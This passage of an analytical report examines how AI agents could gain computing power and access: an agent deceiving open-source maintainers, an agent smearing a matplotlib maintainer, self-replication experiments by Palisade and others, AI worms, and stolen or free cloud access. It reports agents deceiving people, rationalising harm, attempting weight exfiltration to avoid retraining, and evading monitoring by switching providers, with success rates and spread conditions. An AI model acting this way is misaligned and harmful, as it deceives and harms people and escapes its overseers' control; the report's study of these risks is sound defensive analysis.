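AISI could not establish whether the agent knew it was deceiving real people. At one point the agent concluded in its reasoning that GitHub was probably real, but it then treated the developers as characters in the exercise.

Järviniemi and colleagues tested how much this belief mattered. On a long task, a model periodically summarises its work and continues from the summary. The researchers took the summary that Mythos 5 had written just before it submitted the malicious code, added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test, and let the model continue in a simulation. With all 16 added, it continued the attack in every run. But when the researchers asked it directly, it usually answered that an attack would harm a real person.

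The model's arguments that the maintainer was invented were poor. In 90% of its answers about whether the maintainer was real, it cited the project's file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as evidence of invention, though many real developers have such a file. All the clearly invalid arguments that the researchers found favoured the conclusion that let the model continue. They call this motivated reasoning, and Constantin reports that Anthropic's own review called the incident "a serious failure of alignment".

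In *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) puts more of the blame on the instructions, concluding that the models found loopholes in the rules and did not break them. AISI acknowledges that it never told the agents to avoid social engineering. The follow-up experiments partly support Schneier. When the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" to the 16 clarifications, Mythos 5 continued in only 3 of 25 runs. A plain prohibition evidently helps a lot, but an agent that ignores one in 12% of runs still needs supervision.

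An agent's beliefs matter a great deal in deciding how to train it, but they made no difference to the developers, who received the same messages either way. They would not have helped a bank or seller either, because neither had any dealings with the agent to refuse.

### The xz backdoor

The agent in AISI's test had no record as a contributor, and its code quickly aroused suspicion. A more patient attacker can build a record first, as someone did between 2021 and 2024 with xz Utils, a set of data-compression programs. Nearly every version of Linux, the operating system that runs most internet servers, includes xz Utils. Lasse Collin maintained it unpaid.

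In late 2021 a contributor using the name Jia Tan began sending useful changes to xz. In 2022 several other accounts, with almost no history elsewhere, complained on the project's mailing list about slow progress and urged Collin to bring in another maintainer. Collin replied that he had long-term mental health problems and reminded them that xz was an unpaid hobby project. He gave Tan more responsibility, and by early 2023 Tan could merge changes and publish releases.

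In February and March 2024, Tan published two releases containing a backdoor, a hidden way into a computer. It targeted the program that administrators use to log in to servers remotely. Anyone with the right secret key could have run commands on an affected machine without a password. Andres Freund, a software engineer at Microsoft, noticed that logins on a test machine were taking about half a second longer than usual. He traced the delay to xz and published a warning on 29 March. By then the backdoor had reached test versions of several Linux systems, but not the stable versions that most servers run.

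Nobody has publicly established who Tan was, or whether the name stood for one person or a group. Many security researchers suspect the accounts that pressed Collin belonged to the same operation, but this is unproven. Nothing suggests that an AI agent was involved.

As far as anyone knows, Tan needed very little that a firm could have refused to sell. GitHub accounts and mailing lists were free, and Collin made Tan a maintainer. The main requirement was labour, since somebody had to write useful code for more than two years. A person doing this needs an income, so the operation probably had a sponsor or a good deal of spare time. An AI agent would need computing power instead, but its bill might be small because it could submit a few changes a month without running continuously. It could also build track records in dozens of projects under different names, while a human attacker would have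 to choose one or two.

An agent would still have to follow the same plan for years, and someone would have to keep it running. AISI's agent worked for a day and a half, and it exposed its second account by using it to defend the first almost immediately. Both attackers otherwise used similar tactics. They did some useful work and had other accounts, real or suspected, put pressure on the maintainer. Collin eventually shared control of the project with someone who had been helpful for a long time, which was reasonable for a tired volunteer.

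GitHub suspended Tan's account after Freund's warning. As in AISI's case, the firm with the most direct power over the attacker acted once someone else had found the malicious code. Stricter identity checks at registration might have made the attack harder, but would also have turned away honest contributors who prefer not to give their names.

The public cases are also a biased sample, because they include only attacks that somebody caught by noticing a slow login or reading the code closely. An attacker who succeeded undetected would look to the project's users like a helpful contributor. One success by humans and one failure by an agent are therefore too little evidence to judge how often such attacks work.

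### The attack on a matplotlib maintainer

An agent can also pressure a maintainer who rejects its code. In February 2026 an agent under the name MJ Rathbun proposed a small speed improvement to matplotlib, a popular Python library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, one of its volunteer maintainers, rejected the change because the project wanted a human to take responsibility for each change and had set this task aside for people learning to contribute. The agent then researched Shambaugh's own work and published a blog post that named him and accused him of prejudice against AI and of guarding his position out of insecurity.

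Shambaugh wrote on his blog that the agent had tried to bully its way into the software by damaging his reputation. The maintainers did not merge the code, and the agent later posted an apology.

The agent didn't pretend to be human and the change it proposed was not malicious, so this case differs from the disguised attack in AISI's test. It is unclear how far the agent acted on its own. Its operator, who contacted Shambaugh anonymously, denied directing the post but had given the agent written instructions to hold strong opinions and not to back down.

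The agent needed little more than a free GitHub account, a free website, public information about Shambaugh and computing supplied by its operator. By Shambaugh's account, the operator switched between models from several companies so that no single company could see everything the agent did. Such switching makes AI companies less effective as gatekeepers, even though they were the sellers best placed to notice the agent's behaviour. Each could have refused to serve the operator, but would have had to decide after seeing only part of what the agent did.

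The post could also do damage with few readers, because embarrassing one volunteer in front of colleagues and future employers is much easier than persuading a large public. Shambaugh had to answer it himself, whereas a bank that refuses an agent has lawyers and a press office to deal with the complaint. A maintainer with less time or confidence might have accepted the change to avoid the trouble.

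## An AI model that copies itself onto hacked machines

None of the agents described so far had to find its own computing power. An agent without a sponsor would need a constant supply of its own, because a model does nothing unless a processor is running it. Renting that supply would cost money every hour, whereas keeping a stolen credential is free.

*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) estimates that renting one suitable processor costs $1 to $2 an hour. An agent running continuously would pay roughly $700 to $1,400 a month, or $3,600 to $5,800 for a larger model that needs two faster processors. It would also need an income, somewhere to hold the money and a cloud provider willing to rent to it.

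In *Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money*, Dogariu and Pouwelse (2026) tested how a program might keep itself running by renting servers. Their servers share media files and use no AI. Each holds Bitcoin and decides every twelve hours whether to renew its lease, rent another server or pass its money to a healthier one before expiring. On replicas of the Bitcoin network and a hosting marketplace, one server with €10,000 grew into a fleet of 33, and the money ran out on day 153. With simulated income, 40 to 80 servers stayed running over 510 days. A program on a hacked machine pays no rent, but it loses the machine when the owner notices and removes it.

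Researchers studied self-copying well before any model could do it. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, by Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, used the term "autonomous replication and adaptation" for an agent's ability to acquire resources, copy itself and cope with new problems. In 2025 Black and colleagues published RepliBench, which divides self-copying into obtaining resources, getting the model's files out, installing them on a computer and staying there. Banks and cloud sellers matter mainly to the first step, because an agent that buys computing power has to pay and often has to pass an identity check.

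Air and colleagues report that Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed 15 of RepliBench's 20 groups of tasks. To pass, a model needed a better-than-even chance of at least one success in ten tries, which requires a success rate of only about 7% per try. RepliBench also scored the skills separately, so a model could do well at installing files even if it couldn't obtain a machine to put them on. Palisade Research, an AI safety group in Berkeley, later tested the whole sequence, except that the model had to break into a machine instead of paying for one.

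### What a working copy needs

A language model is a set of very large files that hold its weights, the numbers that training produced. To use them, a computer needs inference software, which does the calculations that turn a request into an answer. An agent also needs instructions and a harness, the program that passes the model's commands to the computer and returns the results. All of this requires a machine with enough disk space and a suitable processor. The models in Palisade's experiment needed one or two graphics processors (GPUs) with 80 gigabytes of memory each.

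Of the things a copy needs to run, only the machine has to cost money. The weights of an open-weight model are free to download, and so were the harnesses that Palisade used with such models. An agent can copy its own instructions. A closed model such as Claude or GPT would first have to steal its own weights, which its developer keeps on company servers.

### Palisade's experiment

Earlier work had shown that a model could copy itself if someone gave it access to the second machine. In 2025, Pan and colleagues reported a 70% success rate for this with a model of 32 billion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights). Palisade also required the model to break into the second machine, and tested whether the copy could then break into another.

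In most runs, the researchers set up two isolated environments on a GPU server, each of which looked to the agent like a separate computer. The agent ran in one, and the other contained a web application that the researchers had built with a single security flaw. They prompted the agent to break in, obtain login details and install a working model on the second machine, with no human help after that. With open-weight models, the first agent handed the copying to a second agent so that neither would exceed the amount of text it could process at once.

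The open-weight models were from the Qwen family, made by the Chinese company Alibaba, and they copied their own weights. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 could not access their own weights, so the researchers gave them the files of Qwen3.5-122B to install. The number before the "B" in a Qwen model's name is its size in billions of parameters.

Air and colleagues tracked eight milestones, four for the break-in and four for the copying. The table shows the share of runs that reached each one, excluding runs where the model refused the task.

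| Milestone | Qwen3.6-27B | Qwen3.5-122B | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the web application | 100% | 96% | 97% |
| Obtained login details | 58% | 72% | 97% |
| Logged in to the target | 58% | 66% | 97% |
| Gained administrator control | 58% | 64% | 97% |
| Located the model files to copy | 56% | 26% | 97% |
| Copied the files to the target | 56% | 19% | 97% |
| Started the model there | 33% | 19% | 94% |
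| Got answers from the new copy | 33% | 19% | 81% |

GPT-5.4 produced a working copy in 33% of its runs, the same rate as the much smaller Qwen3.6-27B. The samples were small. Qwen3.6-27B succeeded in 16 of 48 runs, so its true rate could plausibly be between 22% and 47%.

Counting refusals as failures lowers the success rate from 19% to 7% for Qwen3.5-122B, from 33% to 15% for GPT-5.4, and from 81% to 72% for Opus 4.6. A human attacker could probably get around many refusals, since the Qwen models often complied when the researchers presented the same task as a contest or a safety test. Anyone with the weights can also train the model not to refuse. Without either step, refusals could interrupt a chain, because every copy reads the instructions afresh. Qwen3.5-122B refused in none of its 114 runs against the second target in the chain, but in 327 of its 421 runs at the third stage.

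### Newer models got better at installation

Success rates rose quickly from one model generation to the next. Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, produced a working copy in 6% of runs. Opus 4.5 reached 16% that November, and Opus 4.6 reached 81% in February 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 never succeeded, but GPT-5.4 did in a third of its runs. The open-weight model Qwen3.5-35B also never succeeded, but its successor did in 13% of runs despite being the same size.

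Opus 4.6 improved on earlier Claude models mainly in ordinary system administration, such as moving large files and getting software to run on an unfamiliar machine, rather than in hacking. Opus 4 had already gained administrator control of the target in all 36 of its runs, but it copied the files across in only 8 and got a working model in 2. Opus 4.5 also broke in every time and mostly failed at the last step. Developers want their models to get better at system administration because customers pay for it, so a company could hardly hold back this part of the skill without making its product worse.

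### Three machines in a row

For a chain, a new copy has to attack the next machine. The researchers tested this by saving the state of a machine after a successful copy and starting the next run from there, against a target with a different flaw. Qwen3.5-122B succeeded in 19% of runs on the first hop, 9% on the second and 6% on the third. With one try at each hop, the chance of completing all three is

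0.19 × 0.09 × 0.06 ≈ 0.001,

or about 0.1%. If refusals count as failures, it is closer to 0.01%.

However, an agent that fails can often try again. If every try has the same chance of success, Qwen3.5-122B would need about 5 tries on average for the first hop, 11 for the second and 17 for the third, or 33 in all. Air and colleagues say a successful copy takes 30 to 60 minutes. If every try took that long, the chain would take 16 to 33 hours. This estimate is optimistic, because a model that misunderstands a machine may fail the same way every time, and a real owner might notice the early failures.

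The researchers also ran a chain without saved states, on four rented machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India. They gave Qwen3.6-27B one prompt on the Canadian machine and did not intervene again. It broke into the American machine, installed itself there and passed on the prompt. The new copy did the same to the Finnish machine, and the copy there did the same to the Indian one. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes, or about 54 minutes per hop. The last copy was working when the researchers ended the experiment.

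One completed chain proves that this is possible but gives little evidence of how often it would work. If each hop succeeds 33% of the time, a chain with only one try per hop would succeed about 4% of the time. The copies also did not have to search for victims, because the researchers had set up every machine so that the same name in the prompt led to the next target.

### When copies multiply

A chain needs one success at each step. A growing population needs more than that, because owners keep finding copies and removing them. Suppose a copy tries *n* suitable machines before someone removes it, and each try has a chance *p* of producing a working copy. On average, it leaves behind

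*R* = *n* × *p*

new copies. The population grows only if *R* is greater than 1, so each copy needs more than 1/*p* suitable targets.

At 33%, that means more than three. Given the uncertainty in Qwen3.6-27B's rate, the minimum could be from three to five. Qwen3.5-122B would need at least six at its first-hop rate and 17 at its third-hop rate. Opus 4.6 would need only two, but it was installing Qwen's weights, so the next generation would succeed at Qwen's rate.

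Growth can also fail through bad luck. If every copy of Qwen3.6-27B tried exactly four machines, *R* would be about 1.3. A population started from one copy would still die out about 43% of the time, because the first few copies might all fail. An attacker could reduce this risk by starting with several copies.

Time is probably not the main limit. Air and colleagues cite a median of 10 days for companies to detect an intruder. If each attempt took an hour, a copy could make 240 in that time. It might be caught sooner, because moving up to 119 gigabytes of weights and occupying an expensive processor would be conspicuous on many networks. But even in one day it could try 24 machines, if it could find that many.

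Palisade built a public simulator of the spread. It assumes that agents could hack and spread as effectively in the real world as in the experiment, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves*. Under that assumption, the condition for growth is easy to meet. Whether the assumption holds depends on how many suitable machines there are.

### Finding suitable machines

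Palisade's targets were much easier to hack than most real ones. Each had one simple flaw and no firewall or intrusion detection. Each also kept login details for the whole machine where the web application could reach them, which real applications rarely do. Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply* quotes the security expert Jamieson O'Reilly, who compared such test environments to "soft jelly" and expected much less alarming results in a company with even moderate monitoring.

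The targets also had suitable GPUs, because the researchers had rented them for the purpose. Air and colleagues accept that few servers on the internet have such GPUs, and think the main obstacle outside the laboratory would be finding ones that are both reachable and vulnerable. These machines are expensive, so their owners have good reason to watch them.

The security firms SentinelOne and Censys searched for machines running Ollama, a popular program for using open-weight models on one's own computer. SentinelOne's *Silent Brothers* reports that they found 175,108 in 130 countries that anyone on the internet could reach. According to SecurityWeek's *175,000 Exposed Ollama Hosts Could Enable LLM Abuse*, about 23,000 of these accounted for most of the activity over 293 days, and roughly half of all the machines could run code and use outside services.

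Not every machine in these figures is a suitable target. Ollama also runs small models on ordinary laptops, and a machine can answer requests from strangers without having a flaw that lets them take control. If one in a hundred were suitable, there would be about 1,750 targets. That would be enough for a damaging outbreak but not for unlimited growth, since each machine taken by one copy leaves fewer for the others. An agent might also use the model already running on an exposed machine, and then it would not need to install anything.

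### Sharing one processor among many machines

Some copies may not need a GPU of their own. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, June 2026) describes a worm, a program that spreads from computer to computer by itself, that uses an open-weight model to choose its attacks. The model is small enough to run on a single GPU, and the worm installs it on any machine it takes over that has one. On weaker machines, the worm installs only the harness, which sends its queries to a GPU machine the worm already controls.

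The researchers released the worm 15 times, for seven days each, on an isolated network of 33 machines, five of which counted as GPU machines. On average it gained administrator control of 23.1 machines and copied itself to 20.4. It could also use newly published security warnings. On three machines whose flaws had become public after the model's training ended, 41 of 67 attempts succeeded.

This weakens the objection that suitable processors are rare, but the main runs did not test whether the worm could run on stolen computing power. The researchers had too few GPUs to put one in every simulated machine, so the model ran on their own shared GPUs. In a separate test with real GPUs attached, the worm installed the model and launched a copy in 22 of 32 attempts. Guan and colleagues therefore have good evidence that each part of a self-supporting worm works, but weaker evidence that the parts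 work together.

The worm also had advantages that a real one would lack. All the machines were vulnerable, none had antivirus software or an active firewall, and the researchers supplied ready-made tools for copying the program because the model often made mistakes without them. Even so, the worm gained only about three machines a day. Growth was roughly linear at first and then slowed as the easy targets ran out, whereas with a constant *R* above 1 it would have accelerated.

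Refusals and usage limits at AI companies do not affect such a worm, because it uses no company's service. Guan and colleagues call these checks "structurally irrelevant". *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) lists several other defences that still block the worm's routes: dividing a network into separate parts, cancelling stolen credentials, isolating infected machines and fixing known flaws.

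### Cheap household devices

An AI model could also get around the shortage of GPUs by running across many weak machines. Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, tested this for Anthropic by dividing a 26-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 4 among 15 Android television boxes, which cost about $55 each. No single box had enough memory for the model, but together they ran it at 0.39 tokens (words or parts of words) a second. At that speed, a 500-token answer takes 21 minutes, so an agent that has to read error messages and try again could need days for what Qwen3.6-27B did in an hour.

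Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, describes a separate test of spreading, which used a network of eight cloud computers set up to behave like Android devices, with a worm on one of them. GLM-5.2, the open-weight model that Hugging Face used to investigate its break-in, was the only open-weight model tested that completed every step, and it reached all eight machines in four of five trials. But it installed a much smaller model, with 8 billion parameters, according to 华尔街见闻's *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), a Chinese news report on the research. As with Opus 4.6 in Palisade's experiment, a capable model was spreading a weaker one, which would have had to keep the infection going.

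Zhou and Freeman found that small models, with up to 30 billion parameters, could do many of the steps but made mistakes when combining them. If such models keep improving at their past rate, they will match GLM-5.2 on this test by the end of 2026. They also seem able to learn from earlier copies. Nolan reports that when models left notes for their successors, success at setting up a model rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% in later ones.

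Gregory Kurtzer, founder of the Linux distribution Rocky Linux, objected that the experiment "was engineered to succeed". The testing software launched the agents, the prompt told them to spread and the target machines required no login. Anthropic's researchers concede much of this. *A language model on the computer that runs my lights* (Saxton, 2026) notes that they call the results an upper bound and write, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator". Saxton also ran an informal test with a 1-billion-parameter model on a cheap home computer. Given a list of three devices it could control, the model tried to switch on a garage light that was not on the list and did not exist. A model that small may be too unreliable to spread without help.

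Household devices would provide little computing power even if the worm worked. 华尔街见闻 reports an estimate that two million boxes could run 133,000 copies and match some 40 of Nvidia's H100 chips. One known criminal network has controlled about that many devices. At the measured 0.39 tokens a second, the total would be about a third lower. Renting 40 H100s would cost roughly $100 to $160 an hour at the prices Air and colleagues give, so an agent with a modest income could rent as much computing power as two million hacked boxes would provide. The boxes would mainly help an agent that no seller would accept as a customer, or one that wanted to be hard to shut down.

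### Shutting the copies down

A copy running on a hacked machine has obtained the machine, the weights, the software and the instructions without becoming anyone's customer, so coverage is 0/4. On the wider count, it is at least 1/4 if the machine is in a commercial data centre, because the cloud company can switch the machine off. Coverage would be higher if the copy had to download its weights or software. In some of Palisade's runs, agents downloaded the weights from Hugging Face on their own initiative when they could have copied them from the first machine. Hugging Face could block such a download, but it could not stop a copy that already had the files.

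The July break-in ended when OpenAI shut down the agents' runs. No one could shut down independent copies centrally, so defenders would have to find and remove them individually. Futurism reports that Jeffrey Ladish, Palisade's director, thinks a rogue AI will soon be impossible to stop because its copies could be running on thousands of machines in many countries. Palisade's results show that the copying is feasible, but not that thousands of suitable computers are open to attack. Defenders also wouldn't have to remove every copy at once, since the population shrinks if removals outnumber new infections (*R* below 1).

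In all these experiments, the researchers told the agents to spread. The evidence is mixed on whether an agent would choose to do so without being told. Air and colleagues cite an experiment in which Claude 3 Opus tried to copy out its own weights in 35% to 80% of trials after learning that its developer would retrain it to obey harmful requests. But they report that AISI saw no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its evaluations, even as measured ability rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025.

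A person, rather than the AI, could supply the motive. Experts interviewed for Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* were more worried about criminals using agents to automate familiar attacks than about an AI system acting by itself. Criminals already steal computing power for other purposes, and they could give an agent its first machine and tell it to spread.

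## How human attackers use other people's machines and free trials

Human attackers were running operations on other people's computers long before AI agents existed. The evidence on these operations covers years and includes determined attempts by governments and companies to stop them, while most incidents and experiments with agents have lasted hours or days.

### Volt Typhoon

Volt Typhoon is a hacking group backed by the Chinese government. In February 2024 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and its partners confirmed in *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure* that the group had broken into organisations that run communications, energy, transport and water systems. In some cases it had kept access for at least five years. That would put the earliest break-ins in about 2019, although Bamber and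 Shelley (2026), in *Major Cyber Incident*, date the campaign from mid-2021. Dragos, an industrial security firm, reported in 2025 that the group had also spent more than 300 days in the network of a small public utility in Littleton, Massachusetts.

The group hid where it was connecting from by passing its traffic through hijacked routers in homes and small offices. Many were old Cisco and Netgear models that no longer received security updates. The owners had bought the routers and were still paying for their electricity and internet connections, so the group needed no seller.

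US authorities disrupted this network in an operation that began in late 2023. The operation covered thousands of routers, according to *Silent Train* (2026), a report by Lumen, a telecoms company whose researchers helped with the investigation. But Volt Typhoon was already building a replacement. Lumen tracked it for three years and notified hundreds of victims, including defense contractors, satellite communications providers and universities with military ties. The victims also included Energy Department facilities and utilities, according to unnamed sources cited in *China’s ‘Volt Typhoon’ quietly built another hacking network following US crackdown* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

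The replacement is harder to take down because it has no fixed set of devices. The group can assemble a new chain of hacked devices in under two minutes, and its sessions last about four hours on average (Kapko 2026, *Researchers uncover Volt Typhoon’s covert, ephemeral network*). It uses each chain to enter one target and then discards it (Zetter 2026, *Silent Train*). Seizures can still work against groups that depend on something fixed, such as internet domains, which come from commercial registrars that a court can order to act. In August 2026 US authorities seized domains linked to another long campaign that used hijacked devices (Jones 2026, *Federal authorities disrupt China-backed hacking operation targeting US critical infrastructure*).

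### Why access is power

Nobody has publicly shown that Volt Typhoon has switched anything off. Its access is still power in Narayanan and Kapoor's sense, the ability to modify the environment, because the group could probably interrupt some essential services when it chose. In one case that CISA confirmed, the group had reached a control system, a computer that runs physical equipment, and could have reached another. CISA and its partners concluded with high confidence that the group was preparing to cause disruption in a crisis, and that its behaviour did not look like ordinary spying. Lumen's lead researcher, Mike Horka, thinks the group is both spying and preparing for disruption. He told Zetter that his team had seen it take documents about military operations.

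Attackers can also influence people with access they haven't yet used. The Wall Street Journal reported in April 2025 that, at a private meeting in Geneva, Chinese officials had linked the break-ins to US support for Taiwan. The Americans present took this as an indirect admission and a warning, though China denies responsibility in public. *The Cyber Gap*, a 2026 report by Ferren, Segal and Doshi for the Council on Foreign Relations, says China built its hacking apparatus partly to gain "leverage in peacetime". Without anyone buying or selling anything, a government that fears for its water and electricity may act more cautiously.

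This kind of power is fragile, however, because it disappears when the system's owner finds the intruder or replaces the equipment. To threaten a utility, an agent would have to prove that it had access, and the proof would help the utility remove the agent. If such a threat fails, China still has an army and a large economy, whereas an agent might have nothing else to bargain with.

### What Volt Typhoon had to buy

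Hackers linked to China used to rely more on servers they had obtained themselves. In *Defending against China-nexus covert networks of compromised devices* (April 2026), Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and 15 agencies from other countries describe a major shift towards networks of compromised devices. They call these networks a "low-cost, low-risk, deniable" way to connect across the internet, and don't suggest that cloud sellers had been turning the hackers away. The compromised devices were better for the purpose, so a route that needs no seller isn't always slower or worse.

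The hackers may still be customers, because NCSC and its partners have evidence that Chinese security companies build and maintain some of the networks. One of them, Integrity Technology Group, managed a network that infected more than 200,000 devices in 2024. The US Treasury sanctioned the company in January 2025, which makes it hard for American banks and sellers to deal with it but does not stop a client in China from paying it.

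The agencies also found that hackers typically rent a server as the entry point to such a network. If the four inputs are the hijacked devices, access to the victims' networks, an entry server and staff, a commercial gatekeeper could refuse only the server, so coverage is 1/4. Refusing it might achieve little, since the hackers could probably use a hacked server instead.

An AI agent could do much of the technical work. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-backed group had used its Claude models to attack about 30 organisations. The models did 80% to 90% of the work, by Anthropic's estimate, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. Only a few of the attacks succeeded. Lumen writes that attackers also use generative AI to look for exposed devices and set up networks for relaying traffic, although Lumen sells security services and does not claim the AI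 does this unaided.

There is no public evidence that an agent has kept access to anyone's systems for years. The agents that broke into Hugging Face used a hijacked machine as a base for several days, but they made thousands of failed attempts and set off an alarm. Volt Typhoon does very little once it is inside a network, which is much of the reason it goes unnoticed. An agent could shut down and wait without using any compute, but something would have to start it again at the right time, and it would need to keep to the same purpose over many separate sessions.

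### Stolen AI accounts

Hijacked routers are useful for hiding but far too weak to run a large AI model. A thief who wants a model can instead use the account of someone who already pays for one, and the provider bills the account's owner. The security firm Sysdig named this "LLMjacking", after large language models (LLMs). In July 2024, Sysdig saw a tenfold increase in requests to models from such attacks.

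The losses can be large. Google's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) draws on incidents that its security business Mandiant investigated that year. Muncaster's *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m* (2026) reports that fraudulent charges exceeded $100,000 in a single day in some incidents, and reached $1 million at some organisations before anyone cut off the access. At $100,000 a day, charges would reach $1 million in ten days. Air and colleagues cite the same ten days as the median time companies take to detect an intruder. These are the worst cases from one investigator, so they are poor evidence of what a typical theft costs.

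With $100,000, an agent could rent between 2,000 and 4,000 suitable processors for a day, at $1 to $2 an hour each. The comparison is rough because most thieves use the models through the provider's service, where the price includes more than the processor.

A spending limit can reduce the damage from this kind of theft, which a payment check cannot prevent. Denton proposed caps on the wallets that agents control, and a cap on an ordinary customer's account would work similarly. If a company usually spends $500 a day on AI and its provider caps spending at $2,000 a day, a thief can take at most $2,000 that day. The cap would sometimes interrupt honest customers whose use suddenly grew, so many businesses may not want one.

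In December 2024 Microsoft sued ten unnamed people in a Virginia court, which allowed it to seize a website the group depended on. The group had used customers' credentials exposed in public sources to enter accounts at AI services, including Microsoft's own. It altered the services to get around their safeguards and resold the access to people who made sexual images, including nonconsensual images of celebrities. In *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (February 2025), Microsoft named four defendants, in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It had also identified two people in the United States but withheld their names to protect possible criminal investigations.

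The lawsuit seems to have hurt this group. Its members began to blame one another, and some apparently wrote to Microsoft's lawyers to inform on the rest. One message described a service with more than 3,500 users, though Microsoft does not say it confirmed this. Google's figures for 2026 show that the practice continued. A lawsuit also needs a named defendant with something to lose, so it would work against an agent only if a person or company were behind it.

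AI agents have already helped steal credentials on a large scale. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) describes an attacker who broke into an organisation's cloud system and set up several AI agents there. The agents compromised thousands of credentials in under six hours, fixing technical problems and changing their internet addresses without an operator. A person broke in first and gave the agents their goal, so the case is good evidence that agents can steal credentials, but not that an agent chose to.

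An agent built on a closed model such as Claude or GPT could also use stolen AI access to keep itself running. It could run its harness on a cheap computer and send its requests to the developer's servers through a victim's account, so it would not have to steal the model's weights or find a machine powerful enough to run them. OpenAI's agents used exposed credentials to query other companies' services, but no public report describes an agent that kept itself running this way. The developer would still process every request, so it could look for misuse and close the account. The agent would then stop unless it had another stolen account ready.

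### Buying stolen access

Thieves often sell the access they steal. Muncaster reports that, according to Google, some criminals break into accounts while others combine the stolen access and resell it. *LLMjacking* (David, 2026) reports that one service offers unlimited use for about $60 a month, and that Google believes it runs on stolen keys. Renting a single suitable processor costs roughly $700 to $1,400 a month, so a buyer with very little money could get much more from the thieves than from a lawful seller, for as long as the stolen accounts work.

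Criminals also sell access to companies' networks. In 2025 the security firm Rapid7 found that the average asking price was about $2,700. Buyers avoid the work of breaking in, which may make this a good bargain for someone with money and little skill.

An agent needs hacking ability or an exposed credential to take access without paying for it. If it buys access from a criminal instead, it needs money and a way to send it, but no passport or company registration. The seller is still a counterparty that can refuse the deal, but it usually does so because the buyer can't pay or might be working for the police, so it isn't much of a safeguard. The seller may also cheat the agent, which would have little chance of getting its money back through a court or card company.

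Lawful firms can still interfere with the payment. Sysdig describes a marketplace for stolen AI access that took PayPal as well as cryptocurrency. PayPal can close the seller's account, and a buyer who pays that way needs an account too. Paying with cryptocurrency the buyer already holds avoids both checks. Denton's argument about exchanges applies to a buyer who must first convert ordinary money, but not to an agent that has stolen or earned cryptocurrency and spends it directly with criminals.

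If an agent buys stolen access with cryptocurrency it already holds, no commercial gatekeeper has to accept it as a customer. Coverage for that input is therefore zero on the narrow count, even though the agent made the purchase itself. A lack of money could still stop the agent. Mythos 5, for instance, could not pay for a phone number during Anthropic's tests, so it presumably could not have paid a criminal $60 either.

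### PurpleUrchin and free trials

Many cloud companies give away small amounts of computing to attract customers. An attacker who opens thousands of accounts can collect a lot of it, and may need neither money nor a victim's account to do so.

Sysdig reported the best-known case in October 2022 and called it PurpleUrchin. The operators used free computing to mine cryptocurrency, which means doing calculations for a digital currency's network in return for coins. Sysdig found about 2,000 accounts at Heroku, a company that runs customers' applications, 900 at the software-testing service Buddy and more than 30 at GitHub.

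In January 2023 Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported that the campaign was much larger. It traced more than 130,000 accounts at various providers to a group in South Africa that had been active since 2019. At its peak in November 2022, the group was opening three to five GitHub accounts a minute. It also used false or stolen payment cards at companies that let customers run up a bill before paying. The largest unpaid balance Unit 42 found was $190, which is probably too little for a provider to chase.

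The campaign cost the providers far more than it earned the attackers. Sysdig estimated that each free account at Heroku or Buddy cost its provider $7 to $10 a month, so the accounts at those two companies alone would have cost about $20,000 to $29,000 a month. Sysdig calculated that earning one coin of the cryptocurrency Monero, then worth about $150, would cost the providers more than $100,000.

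An agent that wanted computing power for its own use would avoid most of this waste, because it would not have to turn the computing into money. But a language model has to fit into the memory of one machine or a few closely connected ones, whereas mining divides easily into thousands of separate jobs. Zhou and Freeman's experiment with television boxes showed how slow a model becomes when it is spread across weak devices, even with all of them under one person's control. Free accounts at several companies would have slower connections between them and could vanish at any time.

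### What free computing remains

Providers had begun to tighten their free offers before PurpleUrchin became public, because other miners were abusing them too. In 2021 GitLab, a competitor of GitHub, started to require a payment card from new users who wanted free computing time, though it did not charge the card. Heroku ended its free plans in November 2022, giving fraud and abuse as one reason. Providers can therefore add a payment check or withdraw free service when abuse becomes expensive enough. These changes also affect students and hobbyists, who lose a free service or need a card to use it.

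Plenty of free computing was still available in 2025, but the more useful offers usually required some form of verification. Google Cloud gave new customers $300 of credit to use within 90 days, but it required a payment card and did not allow graphics processors during the trial. At Air and colleagues' prices, the credit would otherwise have rented a suitable processor for 6 to 12 days. GitHub gave anyone with an account free computing time on machines without graphics processors.

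Kaggle, a Google-owned site for data scientists, offered more, with about 30 hours of graphics processing a week for users who verified a phone number. One account could therefore keep an agent running about 18% of the time. Each processor had 16 gigabytes of memory, compared with 80 in Palisade's experiment, so it could run only a fairly small model. Free versions of commercial AI services give access to better models, but they limit use and keep the developer's safeguards in place.

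An agent could probably repeat part of what PurpleUrchin did. The group opened its accounts with ordinary automation and no AI, and agents in AISI's test have since got past sign-up checks at GitHub and elsewhere. But those agents registered only a handful of accounts and were not collecting computing power. No public case shows an agent opening thousands of trial accounts or keeping itself running on free computing.

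The main obstacle for an AI agent is probably getting payment cards and phone numbers. PurpleUrchin's operators could use false or stolen cards, while Mythos 5 failed to get even one phone number. An agent that could steal card details or receive codes on someone else's phone would find it much easier to sign up for free trials. But it might gain more by stealing a paying customer's account, since one good account can supply more computing in a day than thousands of free trials.

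## Agents that misuse access they were given

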